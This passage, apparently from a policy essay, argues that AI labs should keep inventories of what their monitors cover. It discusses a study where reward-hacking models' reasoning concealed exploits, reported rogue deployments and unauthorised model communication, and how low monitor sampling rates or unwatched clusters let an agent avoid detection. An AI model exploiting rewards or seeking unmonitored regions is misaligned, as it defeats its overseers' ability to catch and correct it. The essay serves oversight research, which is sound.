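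OpenAI responded by monitoring all outside use in which Astra has tools, which takes significant computing power. Monitoring more transcripts doesn't necessarily make the monitor better at detecting problems in each one. The inventory would therefore list a large area of use as "watched but unmeasured" instead of "unwatched" until someone tested the monitor on Astra's own transcripts.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

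### How a faulty reward makes reasoning less informative

A model's chain of thought can be hard to monitor even when nobody rewards the model for hiding anything, as Yan and Hewitt (2026) show in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained three open-weight models on tasks in which the reward contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded only answers that exceeded it. Another asked the model to compare two answers that people had rated equally good, and gave the highest reward when it strongly favoured the one from Google's Gemini. The third asked for code that passed every test but rewarded only code that passed some and failed others. Control models received a reward that matched the instructions.

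A monitor based on GPT-5.6-luna read the instructions and each model's reasoning, but not its final output. By the end of training, 87% of the outputs from models with the faulty reward exploited it, while 5% of the controls' outputs met the same definition. The monitor flagged only 18% of the exploits. On the first task, some answers were three times as long as the limit allowed, even though the models' reasoning was mainly about staying within it.

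Yan and Hewitt also scored the monitor in a way that penalises false alarms:

**score = adjusted share of exploits flagged × √(share of the trained model's other outputs passed × share of the control model's outputs passed)**

The adjustment allows for exploits that would have happened anyway. On the coding task, one model met the definition of an exploit 67% of the time after training on the faulty reward, compared with 15% for its control, which had only written imperfect code. The faulty reward therefore accounts for 78% of that model's exploits ((67 − 15) / 67), and a monitor that flags 78% of them gets the maximum score on the first factor. A perfect monitor scores 1 overall, and a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The average score was 0.13, and the highest for any combination of model and task was 0.31.

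A monitor that saw the outputs would have spotted an overlong answer immediately, so the result applies to overseers that depend on reasoning. The rewards were also more perverse than most real reward mistakes. And the monitor did badly throughout training, so the study doesn't show a good monitor getting worse. But it shows that a model's reasoning can remain sensible and on topic while its behaviour changes almost completely, and an old recall figure would not reflect that change.

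As a partial remedy, the researchers had a language model look at outputs from different stages of training, along with their rewards, and guess what the reward favoured. They then added this guess to the training prompts. The models began to mention the real aim in their reasoning, for example "We need to produce buggy solution", and the monitor's scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. The remedy must be applied during training, which gives a lab another reason to list its training runs in the inventory.

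### What should trigger a new test

A lab should have entries expire after certain events as well as on set dates. When an entry expires, the region returns to "watched but unmeasured". The old figure can stay in the record, but the lab should stop relying on it.

| Event | Entries that expire | Smallest useful test |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of a model, even an internal one | Every region where the model runs | Planted cases in the new model's own style |
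| A change in training rewards or data | Regions whose overseers read written reasoning | Known bad cases, judged with and without the reasoning |
| A new tool or permission for agents | Regions where agents can use it | Planted cases that involve the tool |
| A change to an overseer's model, instructions, threshold or filters | Every region that the overseer covers | The previous planted cases, plus some new ones |
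| A marked change in traffic | The regions that grew | A random audit of recent cases |
| An incident, at this lab or another | Regions with similar activity | A replay of the incident |
| 90 days without any of these | All remaining recall figures | A short version of the last test |

To use this table, the lab has to know what evidence each overseer depends on, so each entry needs a field for that. The five sources of information in AISI's May report would be reasonable options: a model's behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal activity, its memory and its training to be honest. If a new training method makes written reasoning less informative, the lab can then find every overseer that reads it, since those overseers may well fail together. For the second row, the lab can use the tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI. The paper found that reading written reasoning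 works better than reading actions alone in practical settings, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, so a shift to shorter reasoning is itself a warning sign.

A test on 50 new cases is enough to decide whether the full test is urgent, because it will usually detect a large fall in recall, though it will usually miss a small one. The offline monitor in the invented inventory caught 82% of planted cases in June, so it should catch about 41 of the 50 if its recall hasn't changed. Suppose the lab declares the entry expired when the monitor catches 35 or fewer. An unchanged monitor will fail this test about 3% of the time. A monitor whose recall has fallen to 60% will fail about 95% of the time, and one whose recall has fallen only to 75% will fail about 25% of the time.

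Automation is making frequent tests more practical. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the public bounties it had offered for getting past its biological weapons classifiers. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas a bounty took weeks to months. A lab could run such a system on each new classifier before release. However, the system looks for ways past a classifier. It doesn't measure what share of ordinary bad cases the classifier catches.

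### Anthropic's "eyes on everything"

The closest public commitment to an inventory is in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets safety goals with target dates. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to be moving towards an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development. It aims to establish comprehensive, central records of all its critical development activities and have AI analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and AI models.

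Central records would make reconciliation and searches of old activity much easier. But the goal falls short of an inventory. It covers only internal development, not customers' traffic, and it doesn't mention measuring how often the AI analysis catches bad cases. The word "critical" also lets Anthropic decide which activities count.

The roadmap's log of updates runs to 19 October 2026. None of its twelve entries reports progress on this goal, but that doesn't mean there has been none. Besides extending its offline monitoring, as described earlier, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them, which it designed so that models wouldn't learn to evade it. Most training resumed, but some of the riskiest environments stayed closed until a person could review them. Keeping environments closed until they can be monitored or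 reviewed is a good way to treat an unwatched region where the possible harm is high, because the lab doesn't have to know how likely the harm is.

Another Anthropic project, meant to detect tampering, may also help check that the inventory is complete. Anthropic has begun to sign all its internal token traffic so that it can check that outputs come from a particular set of model weights, and it has already found one harmless fault this way. If the signatures cover every internal route, a count of them would give Anthropic an independent record of what ran to compare with its monitors' logs.

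One entry in the roadmap is also out of date. The description of current safeguards, dated 22 February, rates the risk of catastrophic sabotage as "very low (though not negligible)". It was still there in October, two months after Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low". The statement is accurate as of its date, but a reader who sees only "goals as of October 19th" at the top of the list could easily assume that everything below is equally recent.

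### Can a lab afford it?

An inventory can't list every region, because nobody can list every input that a model might receive. Routes are easier to cover, because every call to a model uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. A lab can therefore account for nearly all the calls on its own machines, even if it can't describe everything in them. A region within a route needs its own entry only when someone has a reason to separate it. Everything else stays in a broader entry, and the lab should treat that entry's recall as an average.

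The amount of work required is a more serious objection. Suppose a lab has 200 regions and wants 100 planted cases in each. If a specialist needs ten minutes to write and check a case, the 20,000 cases would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of one person's work. The lab can reuse many of them, but it also needs new ones because the overseers' developers will have seen the old ones. Testing only the 20 regions with the worst plausible harm would take about 330 hours. The lab could list the other 180 as "watched but unmeasured" with almost no extra work.

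Internal auditors set priorities in much the same way. Gomez and colleagues explain that a risk-based audit plan directs audits to the organisation's most serious risks instead of covering each department in turn. Oversight needs one adjustment, because a region in the "unknown" state has no evidence of risk, and a plan based only on known risks would keep putting it last. It makes sense to reserve part of the budget for identifying these regions, which often takes an afternoon with the billing records rather than a week of writing test cases.

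A lab might also object that checks which find nothing waste time it could spend on better monitors. Anthropic, for example, had promised to review a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with its constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It did so, found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught, and recently stopped running the check routinely. A later repeat also flagged nothing.

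Stopping the review may well have been right, but the published results don't show whether it was. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the review was meant to find conflicts that "Claude itself can detect", so the clean results are reassuring only if Claude would have recognised a problem. Anthropic could test this by planting 50 flawed examples in the sample and counting how many the review flags. If the count is high, Anthropic could record the region as measured and wait for the next change in training. If the count is low, dropping the check would still be right, but the region would need another overseer.

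## Who can check the inventory, and how much of it should be public?

The people best placed to fill in an inventory often have reasons to leave it incomplete. A recorded gap costs money to close, may delay a launch, and can embarrass the team that built the monitor. A court could also later order the lab to produce the record. If nobody searches a region, the lab avoids all of this, and the region looks the same in the inventory as one with no problems.

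### Why a lab may prefer not to look

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that a region has a serious gap. Recording the gap would delay the manager's project by four weeks. If nobody looks, the gap has a 2% chance of causing a visible incident that year, which would delay the project by 40 weeks. Searching delays the project by 1.2 weeks on average (0.3 × 4), while not searching delays it by 0.24 weeks (0.3 × 0.02 × 40). These figures exclude harm to people outside the lab, because the manager doesn't bear it.

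Outside checks can reverse the result. Suppose outsiders examine a quarter of all regions each year and find every gap in them, and each gap they find sets the project back 20 weeks. Not searching then sets the project back about 1.7 weeks on average (0.3 × (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 0.02 × 40)), so the manager does better to search first.

Labs have disclosed more than such a calculation would predict. thezvi credits Anthropic with including alarming facts that it did not have to publish in its August risk report, although this is reassuring only if the company left out nothing worse. Disclosure also brought Anthropic trouble. Less than two weeks after the company reported the July incidents, Casar sent it a list of questions (Casar, 2026), and in September he called its answers insufficient. A lab that had never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to report and would not have faced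 these questions.

### Remedies inside the lab

A lab can start by separating the people who search for gaps from the people who own the monitors. The owners know the system best, but they shouldn't choose which regions to test or decide when a gap has closed.

Separation doesn't help much if nobody acts on the findings. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team noticed its models' unauthorised communication in late May, but that nobody escalated its significance. That was roughly eight weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face became public. The people who search therefore need the right to take a finding straight to someone who can stop the work.

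A lab can also reward people for reporting gaps, or at least stop punishing them. US aviation has done this since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if the aviation regulator later learns of it some other way. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In a lab, a team that records its own gap might get extra staff to close it. If an auditor finds the gap first, the team would have to explain why it hadn't looked.

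Cash rewards are riskier. Engineers who earn a bonus for each gap may report one gap as five, or leave an easy one in place for a colleague to find. The lab can reduce this problem by paying only for gaps in other teams' systems and by basing the payment on how much harm each gap could cause.

Internal auditors are employees, but under their profession's standards they answer to the board instead of to the managers they examine, and they don't audit work they were responsible for in the past year. They could run the reconciliation, choose the regions for testing, and check that each gap marked as closed is closed. Few auditors can judge whether a planted transcript resembles real sabotage, so they would need to borrow specialists, probably from the teams under audit. Their findings also usually stay inside the company, so everyone else has to rely on the lab's account of them.

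### What outsiders have seen, and on what terms

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which evaluates whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and a test of the model alone can't show, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every deployment.

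METR has looked at these procedures several times this year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how they monitored those models, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

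METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and has more than once accepted the conclusion while criticising the evidence. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it relied partly on evidence from outside Anthropic's February report, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no".

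The October review is the most relevant to an inventory. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the risk from misaligned models was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

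Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would probably have overrated the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

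Anthropic has since begun to give a team from METR, an outside evaluator, access similar to an employee's, as it announced in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It hopes this will close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

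OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine, among other things, whether models subvert oversight during internal use and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning.

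The terms of these checks differ a lot:

| Check | Access | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and private information from four companies | Could withdraw silently and redact its own information, but not block publication |
| Rein and Kaufman's test of OpenAI's monitoring, July and August | Code, documents, the monitor's instructions and about a dozen interviews | Could redact whatever it considered confidential or sensitive |
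| Jurkovic and colleagues' review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October | Similar to an employee's | Can require narrow redactions, but has no veto |
| Apollo Research's team inside OpenAI, from November | Within an agreed scope | Can redact and ask for delays, but Apollo may explain the limits of its work |

If companies can withdraw from a report without public notice, readers can infer less from it, even if no company withdraws. Four companies took part in the Frontier Risk Report, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left when it disliked the findings.

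Redactions can also remove a lot. Rein and Kaufman wrote 61 pages about OpenAI's monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI cut this to 38 pages before the leaders of their own organisations received it, and the public got a short post. METR had no independent right to describe what OpenAI had removed.

METR did have a right to disclose redactions when it later studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where evidence is missing, even though they can't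 see it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Testing a claim of full coverage

Evaluators need precise claims to test. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose six on behalf of Apollo Research. They leave out sandboxes and other ways to contain an agent, and concentrate on whether anyone would notice an agent that subverts a monitor and whether the lab would disclose the incident appropriately. The first three claims are:

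1. Coverage: the lab has monitors in every setting where it uses AI internally.
2. Capability: if a rogue deployment occurred inside the lab, the monitors would detect it.
3. Trust: the monitors are themselves trusted. This needs checking because developers often build them from their own internal models.

Checking more settings can never fully prove the coverage claim, because a single unmonitored one would disprove it. The best support would come from an outsider repeating the reconciliation described earlier. An evaluator could take the lab's computing bills, draw 300 jobs at random and ask for the monitor's record of each. If all 300 have one, then by the rule of three the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of billed jobs lack one. The evaluator would also have to look for machines that don't appear in the bills, and send test signals down routes used too rarely to show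 up in the sample.

The test at OpenAI shows how hard this is. METR estimated that 75% to 94% of one body of agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, but this left out agents on OpenAI's internal research service because METR couldn't establish how much traffic that service carried. If the service carried as much traffic as METR counted, and no monitor covered it, the eligible share would fall to between 37% and 47%. METR's estimate of how much of the eligible traffic a fault had left unread was also uncertain, because OpenAI hadn't logged the necessary data.

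Some of the evidence was reassuring. Bot Mutiny reports that the monitor seemed to fail on fewer than 0.2% of requests and that, with a few minor exceptions, it received everything the agents saw. OpenAI's staff had found the fault before the outside evaluators arrived, and they fixed it during the visit. OpenAI has since expanded the system and told METR that it has patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but Constantin notes that the evaluators haven't checked this. An inventory should therefore list the evaluators' figures as July results and mark a new test as due.

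A search for past incidents needs the same scrutiny. Casar asked Anthropic which period, models and types of evaluation its search of 141,006 runs had covered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published a week later, describes them only as runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. A breakdown by month and model might have let an outsider notice that some of January's runs, including the fourth incident, were missing.

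Casar also objected that Anthropic was withholding the logs, so nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurance that production safeguards would have prevented the incidents. The replay that Anthropic later published partly addresses his objection, but a reader can't repeat it without the logs.

### Evaluators who need permission

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that bank supervisors work for the government and banks can't opt out of them, whereas Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to write a milder one.

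Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR also has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, so even a fully independent METR could examine only a small part of what Anthropic does.

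The critics' best evidence comes from METR's own account of its pilot. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgements. It contested few redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which is a loss for anyone who wants to know which lab has the least oversight.

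METR stands by its conclusions, but concedes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, offers a partial solution in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. This would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She also thinks that companies' safety claims are currently mostly too vague to verify, so producing evidence should come first.

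Her remedy depends on what the labs allow evaluators to publish. Six weeks after her essay, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence on research acceleration. Openness also doesn't give evaluators the power to stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

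Dependence on a lab probably makes an evaluator more lenient, so its criticisms are, if anything, more credible. METR has published several, including criticism of serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. Favourable findings deserve more caution, particularly when the evidence behind them is private.

### What publication gives away

The withheld examples changed Jurkovic and colleagues' view of Anthropic's monitoring, which is an argument for publishing more. But a detailed list of unwatched regions would also help anyone who wants to avoid being caught, including AI models, which developers train on public text. A lab could try to filter its own inventory out of its training data, but Anthropic's filters for transcripts of misbehaving models failed unnoticed for several generations, and other developers may not filter at all.

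Some details are much safer to publish than others. If a lab reveals that its monitor reads a random 5% of agents' actions, an agent still can't tell which actions will be read. If it takes 100 harmful actions, the monitor has a 99.4% chance of reading at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). But if the lab reveals that the monitor never reads actions on a certain cluster, an agent can work there with no chance of the monitor catching it. A very low sampling rate is nearly as risky to publish as an exemption. At 0.02%, the rate Anthropic gave for internal traffic in general, the monitor would have only a 2% chance of reading at least one of the 100 actions.

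A lab has roughly four ways to release an inventory:

| Method | What the public can test | What an adversary learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Any entry that outsiders have the means to check | Every open gap | Some gaps take months to close |
| Public totals, private detail | Very little | How much is unwatched, but not where | The lab chooses what to count |
| Delayed release | Old entries | Closed gaps, and the kinds of thing the lab overlooks | A gap that never closes may never appear |
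| Confidential filing to a regulator | Nothing | Nothing, unless the filing leaks | The regulator may lack the skill or will to act |

Combining the last three options makes more sense than choosing one. The invented lab in the previous section could publish that 60% of its model calls are in measured regions, 20% in watched but unmeasured ones, 10% in unwatched ones and 10% in unknown ones. Evaluators with access would check what these figures are based on, and a regulator would receive the full list. The lab would publish each gap after closing it.

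Delayed release needs a deadline, or a lab could keep a gap secret by never fixing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details even if the flaw remains. A gap in an AI lab's oversight may take longer to close, so a regulator could grant extensions, but the lab shouldn't be able to extend its own deadline.

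The lab could also make later edits detectable. On the day it completes an inventory, it would add a long random number to the file and publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The random number stops people from using the hash to test guesses about the contents. When the lab releases the file a year later, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare. A match proves that nobody has edited the inventory since that day, but not that the inventory was accurate to begin with.

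### What the law requires

California and the European Union already require some reporting, but neither specifically requires a lab to list what it doesn't monitor.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places most of its duties on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so California already has a form of confidential filing. However, the summaries don't have to give coverage figures or address risks the lab hasn't assessed.

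The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. One type of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A missing monitor is not an incident in itself. Anthropic's eleven months without classifiers on contractors' traffic would probably not have qualified, since the company found no clear misuse.

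SB 53 may even strengthen a lab's incentive not to look for gaps. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A lab that never searched for gaps therefore has a better chance of defending a claim of full coverage than a lab that has recorded one, although a court might decide that failing to search was unreasonable. But the law also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so internally.

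The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring labs to disclose gaps. It is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. For each model that poses systemic risk, signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a report describing their safety measures and the limitations of those measures. A known gap in monitoring would seem to belong in that report. Signatories have to publish only a summary of it, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They are also expected to make someone responsible for internal assurance, such as a head of internal audit.

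The European rules are weakest on internal use. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. Its recitals exclude a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A research model that never leaves the lab could therefore fall outside the rules, even though such a model caused one of Anthropic's July incidents.

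The AI Office can, however, request information that the Code doesn't require. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failings that include answering a formal information request incompletely or misleadingly. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the office has sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic on subjects including external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. If the office asks for monitoring coverage as a share of a stated total, "we have not measured that" would be an acceptable answer the first time.
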